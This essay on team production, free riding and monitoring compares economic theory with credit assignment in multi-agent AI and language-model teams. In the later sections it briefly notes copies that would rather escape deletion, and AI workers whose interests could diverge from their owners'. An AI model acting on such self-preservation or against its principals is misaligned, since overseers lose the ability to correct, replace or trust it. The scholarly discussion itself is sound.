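# Team production, monitoring and credit assignment in systems of many cooperating AI modules

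## Joint output in firms and shared reward in machine learning

In economics, team production is work in which several contributors make one output that cannot be divided into a separate part for each. Credit assignment, a term from machine learning, means working out which part of a system earned a reward given to the system as a whole. The two subjects developed separately, in the theory of the firm and in research on learning programs, but both start from the same problem, which is that the shared result does not show how much each part contributed. Both apply to AI systems made of many modules, where a module is any part that makes its own decisions or computations, such as a subnetwork, a learning agent, or one language model agent in a team.

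The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the standard example of joint output in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). Two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. An employer who wants to pay each man for his contribution cannot work it out from the total weight loaded that day. If the total is lower than yesterday's, one or both men may have eased off, or the crates may have been awkward to hold.

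Alchian and Demsetz attached a mathematical test to the example. Let Z be the output, and let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts of two inputs, here each man's effort. This is team production if the cross-partial derivative ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero, which means that the first man's marginal product (the extra output from a little more of his effort) depends on how much effort the second man puts in. If Z = 3X₁ + 2X₂, the first man's marginal product is 3 whatever the second man does, the cross-partial is zero, and the output can be divided into 3X₁ from the first man and 2X₂ from the second. If Z = X₁X₂, the first man's marginal product is X₂, the cross-partial is 1, and the output cannot be divided this way. For example, when X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 4, the output is 12. Removing either man reduces it to zero, so if a man's contribution is the output lost without him, each contributed 12, and the contributions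 add up to twice the actual output.

The test is whether each worker has a separate output that the employer could measure. In the inseparable case, no such output exists. Even in the additive case, the total alone does not reveal the contributions: a total of 13 is consistent with efforts of 3 and 2 or 1 and 5.

Alchian and Demsetz define team production by three conditions: production uses several types of resources, the product is not a sum of separable outputs from each resource, and the resources do not all belong to one person. The last condition creates the organizational problem, because a worker who owns his own labor bears all of its strain but gets only part of the proceeds. This condition may not hold for an AI system, since one company often owns every module. People accept the problem when a team produces enough more than its members could separately to cover the cost of organizing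 and disciplining it. Alchian and Demsetz's remedy is metering, which means measuring contributions and apportioning rewards to match. They assign this job to a monitor, who keeps what is left after paying everyone else.

### Minsky's credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the machine version of this problem eleven years earlier in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A program that plays chess or checkers gets a definite result at the end of the game, but a vast number of internal decisions contributed to the win or loss, and the credit has to be divided among them. If there were a million decisions, each could be given a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this works only where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines of that sort are correspondingly weak at solving problems.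 Such independence is very nearly the separable case that Alchian and Demsetz define with derivatives.

Minsky could point to the failure of a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a simple simulated computer and ran them on small tasks, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After each success, it made the instructions of the successful program more likely to appear again in the same positions. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Friedberg and his colleagues partly blamed the search, which changed one instruction at a time and so moved in steps too small to find anything. Minsky blamed the practice of crediting individual instructions, because a single instruction achieves little by itself and credit for a working program belongs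 to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines.

A reward is a number that scores how well things went. A policy is the rule a module uses to choose its actions, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A gradient lists, for each adjustable number in the network, how fast the score would rise if that number increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the numbers by a small amount in the direction that raises the score.

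In the simplest method of learning from reward, known as REINFORCE, the step follows the average of

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the policy, aₜ is the action at time t and sₜ is the situation in which the module took it. Each term in the sum is the direction that would make one of the actions more probable. R, the reward for the whole run, multiplies every term alike. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, finds the same crudeness in GRPO, a later method. GRPO takes the reward for one attempt, subtracts the average over a group of attempts at the same task, and applies the result to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. The choice of the right tool and the formatting of the answer get identical credit. In one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000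 tokens per attempt, so Minsky's millionths are no longer much of an exaggeration.

### How far the two problems match

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, drew the parallel between organizations and learning systems in his 2019 post *The Credit Assignment Problem*. He defines the problem broadly, as using feedback on a task to improve a strategy made of interacting pieces. The pieces may be rules, people or a neural network, and the feedback may be money or a reward signal.

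Demski's main illustration comes from classifier systems, a type of learning program from the 1970s onward that consists of many small rules. The "Michigan" school gave credit to individual rules, which he compares to a firm that promotes and fires its staff. The "Pittsburgh" school scored whole sets of rules, which he compares to consumers choosing between corporations. Under the Michigan school's early accounting scheme, rules that produced good outputs received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. Some rules, which Demski calls parasites, accumulated money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. This free-riding arose from selection under a flawed accounting scheme, not from any desire to avoid work.

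*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) applies team production theory directly to MetaGPT and ChatDev, systems in which language model agents take specialized roles in writing software, and argues that they face exactly the problems the theory addresses. It bases the parallel on the general premise that agents invest in a shared objective while each bears its own costs. That premise needs checking case by case, since a language model agent does not pay for its own tokens.

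With that reservation, the terms line up as follows.

| In the firm | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Output, such as the weight on the truck | Reward, one score for the joint result |
| Marginal product: extra output from a little more of one input | Counterfactual contribution: the joint result minus the result had one module acted differently or been absent |
| Metering | Credit assignment |
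| Shirking | The lazy agent, a module that contributes little in a team with a shared reward |
| The manager who watches the workers | The critic or judge, a model that scores actions along the way |

Some of these pairs match less closely than others. Marginal product measures the effect of a small change, whereas counterfactual contribution often measures the effect of a large one. In the example of Z = X₁X₂, the marginal products were 4 and 3, but removing either man reduced output by 12. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a method for training teams of language models that compares the joint outcome with an estimate of the outcome without one agent's contribution, holding the other agents fixed. An employer can hardly repeat the same day with one loader missing. Engineers have an advantage here because they can often rerun a software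 team, although each rerun takes computing time.

The critic is also an odd sort of manager. It is typically a network that learns to predict the eventual reward, so an action counts as good if the prediction rises after it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already did something similar. It compared its quick evaluation of a position with the value it got by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference at each move without waiting for the end of the game. A judge, in current usage, is a language model that reads the record and grades it. Neither the critic nor the judge has a share in the proceeds. "Shirking" implies a motive, but "lazy agent" should mean only a module that does little, for whatever reason.

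The most important difference between pay and reward in training is that reward is an input to a rule that alters the module itself, whereas pay steers a worker who already has preferences. The loader liked money and disliked strain before anyone hired him, and a wage changes which action suits him best without changing his tastes. Minsky's simplest model of learning shows how reward works differently. An animal turns right with probability p, and after a right turn that the trainer likes, the model replaces p with θp + (1 − θ), where θ is a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.9 and p is 0.5, the new p is 0.55. Nothing in the formula represents wanting the reward. Minsky writes that reinforcement "does not initiate behavior, but merely selects" from the behavior that has occurred.

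In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that most humans dislike work, while designers can "ostensibly" give AI agents reward functions that prevent shirking, which would make monitoring unnecessary. They seem well aware that this may not hold in practice. They liken specifying a reward to writing a contract, which never covers every contingency, and accept that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimizing. Training might also leave a module with something that works like a preference, in which case the economist's model of a worker would become relevant again. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behave like textbook maximizers of expected utility, and other work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. The absence of a natural distaste for work therefore removes one reason to expect shirking, but does not establish what disposition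 a trained module has instead.

### Three ways to tie a module to the joint result

How far the analogy with firms holds depends on how the joint result reaches the module. The module may receive it as a gradient through the whole system or as a single reward number, or it may receive no result and only an instruction to help the team.

Engineers can connect modules so that the entire system is one differentiable calculation, then compute how the final score responds to every adjustable number in every module. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, computes all these slopes in one backward sweep. Demski describes it as turning global feedback into local feedback. If output is Z = X₁X₂ and the modules' efforts are X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 4, the first module's slope is 4 and the second's is 3, which are their marginal products. The algorithm can find these even though the production function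 is inseparable, because it works from the function itself, whereas the employer in the truck example sees only the total output. But if both efforts start at zero, both slopes are zero and training changes neither module, even though raising both efforts together would increase output.

When modules share a single reward number, each has its own policy and receives only R from the joint result. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared this arrangement with one that uses a gradient, on the same kind of team. Their agents each observed part of a situation, shared one team reward, and had to develop a code of messages. In the reward version (RIAL), a sender that tried a useful message earned a reward only if the receiver already interpreted it correctly and acted on it. Otherwise training discouraged the message.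 In the gradient version (DIAL), the message during training was a real number with some noise added, and it went directly into the receiver's network. Training could then pass the receiver's error back to the sender as a direction in which to adjust each component of the message. After training, the system rounded the messages to zeros and ones and the agents ran separately. Foerster and colleagues argue that the gradient leaves less to trial and error. No agent in either version had a private cost or a private goal, so differences in willingness cannot explain any difference in learning between the two versions.

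The gradient is mostly unavailable for language model agents that act in the outside world. As Zhang points out, calls to other software and the execution of code break the chain of derivatives. That leaves only the final score. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) describes giving all agents the same global reward as a common strategy that leaves them unable to distinguish their own contributions. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, two agents receive the same signal even when one contributes little or does harm.

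Rewarding each member according to the joint result can still work over many rounds. Demski gives the example of a company that earns $100,000 in a quarter and doesn't know whether its chief executive deserves the credit. The company can pay the executive a fraction of the sum anyway, because over enough quarters the influence of other factors should average out, leaving the effect of the executive's own actions. To reduce the number of rounds needed, researchers often use a difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one module's action had been replaced with a default.

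Some researchers have tried to restore the gradient in teams of language models. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Communicate* that text is the obstacle, because a message in discrete words stops the gradient at the boundary between two agents. In their system, DiffMAS, agents instead pass along their key-value caches, the internal numerical record that a language model keeps of what it has processed. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DiffMAS scored 76.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, against 50.0% both for a single model and for a team that communicated in text, a gain of eight problems out of 30. It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from teaching the agents to work together, because DiffMAS was fine-tuned on 210 mathematics problems, while the single-model baseline simply generated answers. The paper is also inconsistent about what is trained. In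 the mathematical description, gradients run through every stage, but in the overview of the method, the earlier agents build the cache without gradient updates and training changes only a small set of parameters added to the final agent. *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further by passing credit back to the links between agents according to their contribution to the final prediction, but it trains only the links and leaves the agents as they were. "End-to-end" training of a language model team can therefore leave some or all of the models unchanged.

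*Beyond tokens* (2026) gives a standard description of a multi-agent language model system: several agents, a channel for messages, and a controller that decides which agent speaks when. Each agent has a system prompt for its role and perhaps some tools. The description does not include reward. A developer can assemble such a team in an afternoon from models that other people trained, and the team's success or failure does not change the models.

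Some developers do use the team's result to revise the agents' prompts. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which language model critics score each agent and each round of a discussion. The method then revises the prompts of whichever components seem to be holding the team back. Each role keeps one prompt through all the rounds so that the critics can tell a consistently weak role from a chance error. This is perhaps the closest method in the field to ordinary management, since a manager can rewrite employees' job descriptions but can't alter how they think.

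If a team of agents is given only an instruction and no shared reward, a shared reward in that team cannot have taught an agent to do little. The cause must be the wording of the instruction, the model's abilities, or habits from its earlier training, which may well have used a reward number for a quite different task.

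## The view that shared output leads to free riding

A worker on a team bears all the strain of their own work but gets only part of the proceeds, so economists expect every member, even one who likes the job, to do somewhat less than would be best for the team. If AI modules resemble workers in the relevant way, a developer who gives ten modules one shared score should expect the same of each module. Whether modules resemble workers in this way depends on the argument's assumptions, which are easiest to see in the human case.

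### Alchian and Demsetz's case for a monitor

Alchian and Demsetz start from the choice between income and leisure, where leisure includes working less hard on the job as well as time away from it. People who work alone lose all the output they would have produced in an hour of rest, so they rest only until they value another hour of rest less than that output.

Finding out who did what in a team takes effort. When one member relaxes, output falls, but nobody can easily trace the loss to that member, so the whole team shares it. Because each member bears only part of the loss from their own leisure, they all take more of it, and the team produces less. Alchian and Demsetz add that every member would prefer a team in which nobody, themselves included, shirked, since they all end up with more leisure and less income than they would choose if each bore the full loss from their own shirking.

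The free-riding argument depends on the cost of detecting shirking. If detection were free, an employer could cut each worker's pay by exactly the value of the output lost to that worker's shirking, and workers would bear the full cost of their leisure. When detection is expensive, a sensible team tolerates some shirking, because beyond a certain point catching more of it costs more than it saves.

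Alchian and Demsetz give two reasons why competition for places on the team does not work well as a remedy for shirking. An outsider could offer to replace a shirking member for a smaller share of the proceeds, but would need to know who is shirking and by how much, and that information is hard to get. The newcomer would also have at least as much reason to shirk as the person who left. Someone who replaces a member on a 10% share and accepts 5% will bear only a twentieth of any loss they cause.

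Alchian and Demsetz therefore rely on a monitor. The monitor could also shirk, and so could a second monitor hired to watch the first, so Alchian and Demsetz let the monitor keep what is left after everyone else is paid. This monitor, whom economists call the residual claimant, bears the full cost of their own inattention. The monitor also needs the right to observe the members, to be the common party to all their contracts, to hire and dismiss them, and to sell the whole position. Alchian and Demsetz identify this bundle of rights with ownership of the classical firm. They expect profit sharing to survive mainly in small teams and in work such as law, where watching someone at a desk reveals little about how hard they are thinking.

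### Holmstrom's theorem

Alchian and Demsetz assumed that sharing the output would leave members with weak incentives. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982) showed that no cleverer way of sharing does better as long as the members divide the entire output among themselves. ("Moral hazard" is the temptation to take less care or effort when somebody else bears part of the cost and cannot see what you are doing.)

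The lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) work through the proof. A team has n members. Member i chooses an effort aᵢ, which has a monetary cost to that member of vᵢ(aᵢ). The team's output x rises with each member's effort and has no random component. Since nobody can observe the individual efforts, pay can depend only on x. Member i receives sᵢ(x), and the payments always add up to x.

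The team's surplus is its output minus everybody's effort costs. It is greatest when a little more effort by any member would add exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But a member who cares about their own pay and effort stops at a different point:

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Here sᵢ′(x) is the member's marginal share, the part of each extra dollar of output that goes to that member. The two equations agree only if this share is 1, so efficiency requires every member to receive the whole of each extra dollar. But the team has only one extra dollar to divide, so the marginal shares must add up to 1, and they cannot all equal 1 if the team has more than one member.

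Suppose a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts, and an effort of a costs a member a²/2. Increasing effort adds to output at a rate of 1 and to cost at a rate of a, so the best effort is 1. Ten members working at this level produce 10 at a total cost of 5, which leaves a surplus of 5. If they split the output equally, each receives a tenth of whatever they add and stops at an effort of 0.1. Output then falls to 1, total cost to 0.05, and the surplus to 0.95.

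No member can gain by working harder alone. If one member went back to an effort of 1 while the others stayed at 0.1, output would rise to 1.9, but that member would receive only 0.19 and bear a cost of 0.5. Changing the fixed percentages would not help either. If member i gets a fraction sᵢ of the output, the surplus is 1 minus half the sum of the squared fractions, which is largest when the fractions are equal.

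The loss also grows with the size of the team.

| Members | Effort of each on equal shares | Total output | Surplus | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 |

In this example, a hundred people produce no more than one person does. Real teams are surely not this bad, but theorists expect hidden effort to affect the size of firms. Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* models production in which one person's shirking can greatly damage the product. In that model, moral hazard keeps the firm below its ideal size only when the employer can observe nothing except the team's output.

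The derivation with marginal shares assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. A contract could instead contain jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target, but a separate argument shows that jumps do not prevent free riding either. Suppose that all ten members are working at an effort of 1 and that one considers dropping to 0.9, which would save that member 0.095 in effort. To deter this, the contract must cut the shirker's pay by at least 0.095. Because nobody can tell from total output who shirked, it must cut every member's pay by at least that much, or at least 0.95 in total. But the members always divide the whole output, which has fallen by only 0.1, so their total pay can fall by only 0.1. Border generalizes this argument to any contract that hands out exactly what the team produces.

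Under the theorem, members free-ride even when there is no noise and their effort fully determines output. The theorem also assumes that members must divide the reward, as people must divide money, whereas the developer of an AI system can give every module the full score.

### Breaking the budget

Holmstrom's remedy is to stop dividing the whole output among the members. In the ten-member example, a contract could promise each member 0.8 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. If the others work fully, a member who works at an effort of 1 keeps 0.3 after effort costs, while one who eases off even slightly loses the 0.8 and saves at most 0.5. Each member then does best by working fully too, and no one has to monitor the others.

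A contract can threaten to withhold the output from the team if it misses its target, but the threat may not be credible. Suppose the target is 10 and the team produces 9.9. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that the members would then all prefer to abandon the contract and share the 9.9. If they can foresee this, the threat will not deter them from free riding. They need an outsider, known to economists as a budget breaker, who has a right to the output after a failure and will insist on taking it.

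This is a different role from the one Alchian and Demsetz gave the owner. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that, on Holmstrom's account, shareholders are useful even if they do no monitoring, because their claim on the profit means the workers need not receive everything. Holmstrom took this as a reason to expect firms that partly separate ownership from labor to do better than partnerships.

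Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that the budget breaker can gain by making the team fail, which gives members reason to distrust the scheme. Under the contract above, the budget breaker receives 2 when the team succeeds, since output is 10 and the members get 8. If one member does nothing, output is 9, the team misses its target and the budget breaker takes all 9. The idle member gives up a net gain of 0.3, so the budget breaker can secretly bribe them with slightly more than that and keep almost 8.7. The other nine members are paid nothing for their work. Members who expect this will not work hard. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as an explanation of why active monitoring is more common than budget breaking, even though budget breaking would save the cost of supervision.

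The contract can also fail without bribery. If a member expects the other nine to do nothing, reaching 10 alone would cost 50 in effort, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium. The textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) explains that the contract works because the slightest shirking by any member loses the reward with certainty. If luck also affects output, or if members do not know exactly where the target lies, a little shirking only slightly raises the chance of failure, and free riding returns.

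Suppose luck adds or subtracts anything up to 5, with every value equally likely. Near the target, one extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. With a payment of 0.8, this is worth 0.08 to the member, even less than the 0.1 from equal shares. A payment of 10 to each member would restore full effort, but it would cost the outsider 50 on average, while the team produces only 10. The outsider could afford this only by charging the members a large fee in advance.

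Risk aversion offers another way to prevent free riding. Holmstrom's theorem assumes that members value each dollar equally. Rasmusen shows that members who dislike risk enough, or who have enough wealth to lose, can work efficiently under a contract that distributes the entire output. After a shortfall, a "scapegoat" contract fines one member chosen at random and divides the proceeds among the others. A "massacre" contract fines everyone except one randomly chosen member, who receives everything. Under either contract, a shortfall lowers the average payment only a little, but fear of the lottery is enough to prevent shirking. The massacre contract is riskier, and Rasmusen proves that it works whenever any other contract that distributes the whole output would. Neither lottery takes place if everyone behaves as predicted, but few workers seem likely to accept such a contract.

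A more practical possibility is to measure more than one thing. Battaglini, in *Joint Production in Teams*, considers a team whose output has m dimensions, such as quantity and quality, and whose members may each make several kinds of decision. Let kᵢ be the number of kinds of decision that member i makes. An efficient contract that hands out the entire output, and limits how much any member can lose, generically exists if and only if

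(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / (n − 1) < m

"Generically" means leaving aside special cases. If ten members each choose one level of effort, the left side is 10/9, or about 1.1, so the team needs at least two dimensions of output. If each member makes five kinds of decision, the left side is about 5.6, and the team needs at least six.

The inequality can be explained geometrically. If output has one dimension, any of the ten members could have caused a given shortfall, so the contract must punish them all. If it has two, each member's shirking produces a different path of possible results, and normally the target is the only point common to all ten paths. So when a result misses the target, at least one member could not have caused it alone. The contract can give the output to that member and punish the others, so none of it has to go to an outsider. But the second dimension doesn't help if both dimensions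 depend only on the sum of the efforts, because it then adds no information.

Battaglini's result weakens the economists' case considerably, at least in principle. The contract only has to rule somebody out, which doesn't require measuring each member's contribution. But the employer must know precisely how every member's decisions affect every dimension of output, and employers rarely know this. Holmstrom also emphasized information when he considered paying members according to how they compare with one another. He found that competition among them is useful only for the information it reveals.

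### How much people free-ride

People do hold back in groups, though by much less than the ten-member example would suggest. The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined the results of 78 studies comparing people's effort in collective and individual work. Effort was lower in collective work by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, which would put the average person in a group at about the 33rd percentile of people working individually.

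The effect varied a great deal, depending especially on whether anyone could evaluate each person's contribution, as Alchian and Demsetz would predict. It also depended on people's culture, how meaningful the task was, and how well they expected their co-workers to perform. The economists' model leaves out these last three factors because it considers only pay and effort.

In *Monitoring in Teams*, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2008) tested Alchian and Demsetz's theory more directly. They put 180 students at the University of Erfurt into anonymous groups of six, each with five team members and one observer. In every round, each member received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a joint project, which tripled the contributions. If the team split the proceeds equally, a member got back only 0.6 of a token for each one contributed. A selfish member would therefore keep all 10,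 although each member would earn 30 if they all contributed everything.

Monitoring, which each member could buy one unit of for one token, could change this. Once the team had bought enough units (two in some groups, four in others), half of the proceeds went to members in proportion to their contributions, and with five units, all of the proceeds did. Either rule made it profitable to contribute everything. Alternatively, the observer, who corresponds to Alchian and Demsetz's residual claimant, could do the monitoring and take 25% of the team's proceeds.

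Members are also tempted to free-ride on monitoring itself, because everyone benefits from it but only the buyer pays. Where the team needed two units, the theory allows an outcome in which exactly two of the five members pay, but it does not provide a way for them to agree on which two. A purely selfish group could easily end up with no monitoring.

The groups first played five rounds without monitoring. Contributions began at about half of the tokens and then declined, as they usually do in such experiments. The groups then tried both kinds of monitoring. When the members did the monitoring, they bought enough of it to make full contribution worthwhile in 95% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the observers. The groups then voted three times on which system to use, and they chose the observer in one of the 72 votes.

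They managed this mainly by buying more monitoring than they needed. Groups that required four units bought exactly four only 18.3% of the time, and often all five members paid. This was cheap insurance, since a member who paid unnecessarily lost one token, whereas missing the threshold could cost about twenty. The observer was expensive by comparison. The observer's fee, a quarter of the proceeds, could reach 37.5 tokens for a service that cost the observer between two and five. The votes therefore reflect the observer's price as well as the members' willingness to watch one another.

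When Grosse and colleagues tripled the cost of monitoring for members but not for the observer, the observer won 61% of the votes. Even then, the groups that kept monitoring themselves earned more than those that hired the observer.

A further version with eight new groups changed the payoffs so that no selfish member would ever buy monitoring, whatever the others did. This version comes closest to the situation Alchian and Demsetz had in mind. Average contributions were 3.72 tokens without monitoring, 5.19 when members first monitored themselves and 6.51 when the observer first did so. Only one of the eight groups voted for the observer at the first opportunity. But the members' monitoring then declined, and four groups chose the observer in the next round of voting and five in the last.

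So the theory does predict how a team of this kind eventually behaves if the incentives to free-ride on monitoring are strong enough. It is less clear how often they are that strong. Grosse and colleagues struggled to find payoffs that produced the pure free-rider problem, and small changes made it disappear. They suggest that the conditions under which mutual monitoring fails may be "somewhat special." Monitoring in the experiment was also unrealistically good, because pay was tied to contributions automatically and no one was wrongly blamed.

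Evidence from actual workplaces is even harder to reconcile with the simple theory. In *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, Barton Hamilton, Jack Nickerson and Hideo Owan (2003) studied a garment factory that moved over three years from paying workers for their individual output to paying teams for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although Holmstrom's argument implies that effort should fall.

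The most productive workers tended to join the teams first, even though many of them lost money. Teams with a wider mix of abilities produced more than uniform teams with the same average ability. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that members learned from one another, and that fast workers could press slower ones to do more. The gains were greatest in the earliest teams and shrank as more of the workforce joined. The whole 14% can't be attributed to the change in pay, because the factory reorganized the work at the same time. Teamwork could have made the sewing more efficient while somewhat weakening each person's incentive, but the benefits of working together were evidently larger than any free riding.

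The garment factory does not seem to be an exception. Most of the evidence that Grosse and colleagues review on worker-owned firms, profit-sharing firms and self-managing teams suggests that workers put in more effort than average with fewer supervisors than usual. Firms that choose profit sharing may differ from other firms in other ways, so this does not show that sharing causes the extra effort. But it is evidence against the claim that joint pay without a boss who claims the residual generally leads to idleness.

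### Peer pressure and repeated dealings

Holmstrom's theorem restricts what pay can depend on, not what team members know about one another. A garment worker may see that the person at the next sewing machine is slacking, even if the employer sees only the number of finished garments, and can respond with a sharp remark.

Suppose that in the ten-member example, each unit of effort a member withholds brings disapproval that feels as bad as losing 0.4 in pay. An extra unit of effort is then worth 0.1 in money and 0.4 in avoided disapproval, so the member works at 0.5 instead of 0.1. Disapproval as bad as losing 0.9 would raise effort to 1. Unlike pay, disapproval does not come out of a fixed budget, so everyone on the team can face the full amount at once.

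Repeated dealings require less than peer pressure, which needs members who can observe each other and care what the others think. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists repeated play and the budget breaker as the two standard solutions, because members who expect to work together again can sustain full effort through bonuses they have an interest in honoring.

An even simpler arrangement works in the example. The ten members share output equally and all work at an effort of 1, on the understanding that if the total ever falls short, everyone will drop to 0.1 from then on. A member who cheats by choosing an effort of 0.1 while the others produce 9 ends the month with 0.905 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.405. In every later month the member receives 0.095 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.405. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only for someone who cares more about this month than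 about all future months combined. The same condition holds for a team of any size, and the members need to see only the total. A chance fall in output would spoil the arrangement, however, because it would look like cheating and set off the punishment.

Both explanations fit the garment factory, where people worked alongside the same colleagues for months, but neither fits the Erfurt experiment very well. The students sat in separate compartments, did not know who else was in their group and could not communicate, so they could not reproach each other. They also knew that they would play exactly thirty rounds. Selfish players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

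Grosse and colleagues think that some of their subjects were conditional cooperators, people who are willing to contribute as long as others do too. In support of this, they found that the students who contributed most in the first round, before any monitoring was available, also tended to pay for more monitoring later.

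## The view that modules with one owner and one goal have no reason to shirk

Alchian and Demsetz wrote about people who own their own labor. They gave three reasons for setting aside the case in which one person owns every input: slavery is prohibited, a risk-averse buyer may not want to borrow enough to buy everything the team uses, and buying an asset for a short job and reselling it can cost more than renting it. The first reason does not apply to software, and the other two matter little to a company that already has the model and the computers to run it.

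Ownership does not end shirking by itself. A slave owner has legal title to all the labor on a plantation, but the slaves still bear the strain of the work and gain by easing off when the overseer is elsewhere. Single ownership removes the need to divide the output among several owners. Whether a company's own modules have a reason to shirk therefore depends on whether they bear any burden that the company does not. The company pays for the chips and the electricity, and a module bears no burden unless the developer has written a penalty for effort into its training objective or training has left it with something like a distaste for long tasks.

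Even if modules have no reason to shirk, the company still needs to measure their contributions to improve or replace them, though not to discipline them.

### Team theory

Economists had a theory of groups without conflicting interests well before 1972. Jacob Marschak introduced the "team" as a particularly simple form of organization in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and later developed the theory with Roy Radner in *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. This definition is much narrower than Alchian and Demsetz's, since it rules out the separate interests that concerned them. Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams* that standard team problems involve no incentive problem because there is no conflict of interest. Pratt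 and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, write that members of such a team have "an automatic incentive to co-operate," within the limits of what they can tell one another.

Those limits can make the problem hard. Suppose two airline clerks in different cities can each sell the last seat on a flight. Each has a customer with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The airline gains 100 if one clerk sells the seat, loses 200 if both do, and gets nothing if neither does. Both clerks want only what is best for the airline.

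If each clerk sells whenever a customer appears, exactly one of them sells half the time and both sell a quarter of the time. The average result is 50 − 50 = 0. If only the first clerk ever sells, the average is 50, and no other rule does better unless the clerks communicate. If they can telephone each other before selling, they fill the seat whenever at least one customer appears, which raises the average to 75, so the telephone is worth up to 25 per flight. Team theory is largely about questions like these: who should decide what, and which information is worth sending.

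Without a telephone, the second clerk turns away every customer under the best rule. Any sale by this clerk would make the airline worse off on average, but someone who counted sales would conclude that the clerk was shirking. A module's low contribution is therefore weak evidence of bad incentives, because a well-designed team may have nothing useful for it to do.

### The claims about copies

Several writers expect AI systems to fit team theory much better than people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists goal coordination among the advantages of digital minds. A large organization loses efficiency because its members never fully share its purpose, whereas a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal would avoid this loss. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, likewise lists "perfect co-operation" alongside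 the ability to make copies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. The copies would set the strategy for every product and review every change to the code. Patel writes that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when their own interest differs. Its employees would all be pursuing Google's profits. He is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

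Patel makes a large exception in a footnote to the essay. The principal-agent problem between the AI workers and the human shareholders is expected to get worse there, because the workers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing. So copies might agree perfectly with one another and still not do what the owner wants, in which case the owner would gain little from the absence of free riding within the team.

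Patel also considers an evolutionary process inside the firm that would give departments more capital and computing power if they perform well. This would bring back many of the problems that the copies were supposed to remove. Somebody would have to measure each department's performance, and the process would favor departments good at getting resources, just as early classifier systems favored parasitic rules good at collecting money.

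A more basic difficulty is that agents with identical preferences may still want different outcomes. A hundred copies of a person who cares only about their own comfort would each want the comfortable chair for themselves. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) takes this into account. It defines a "superorganism" as a group of software copies of human brains in which each member will sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Members would accept deletion when a fresh copy could do the job better, whereas self-concerned copies would rather escape. Shulman thinks that competition would favor superorganisms, and that developers could select and train for the right motives. But the original must have those motives before it is copied, because copying doesn't add them.

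### Giving every module the full reward

The argument can be made without assuming anything about the motives of copies, because a reward in training is a number that a developer can give to every module in full.

Groves came close to this point while studying employees who care only about their pay. He compared two ways for the head of an organization to make them behave like a team. The first pays a wage to employees who make the right decision and nothing to those who don't. This singles out poor performers, but the head must know what everyone decided and what they should have decided. The second pays each employee a fixed sum plus a fraction of the organization's payoff. The head then needs to know only the payoff, and still no employee gains by departing from the best joint decision. In a footnote, Groves adds that if the payments are regarded as "success indicators" rather than money,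 they need not add up to any particular part of the payoff.

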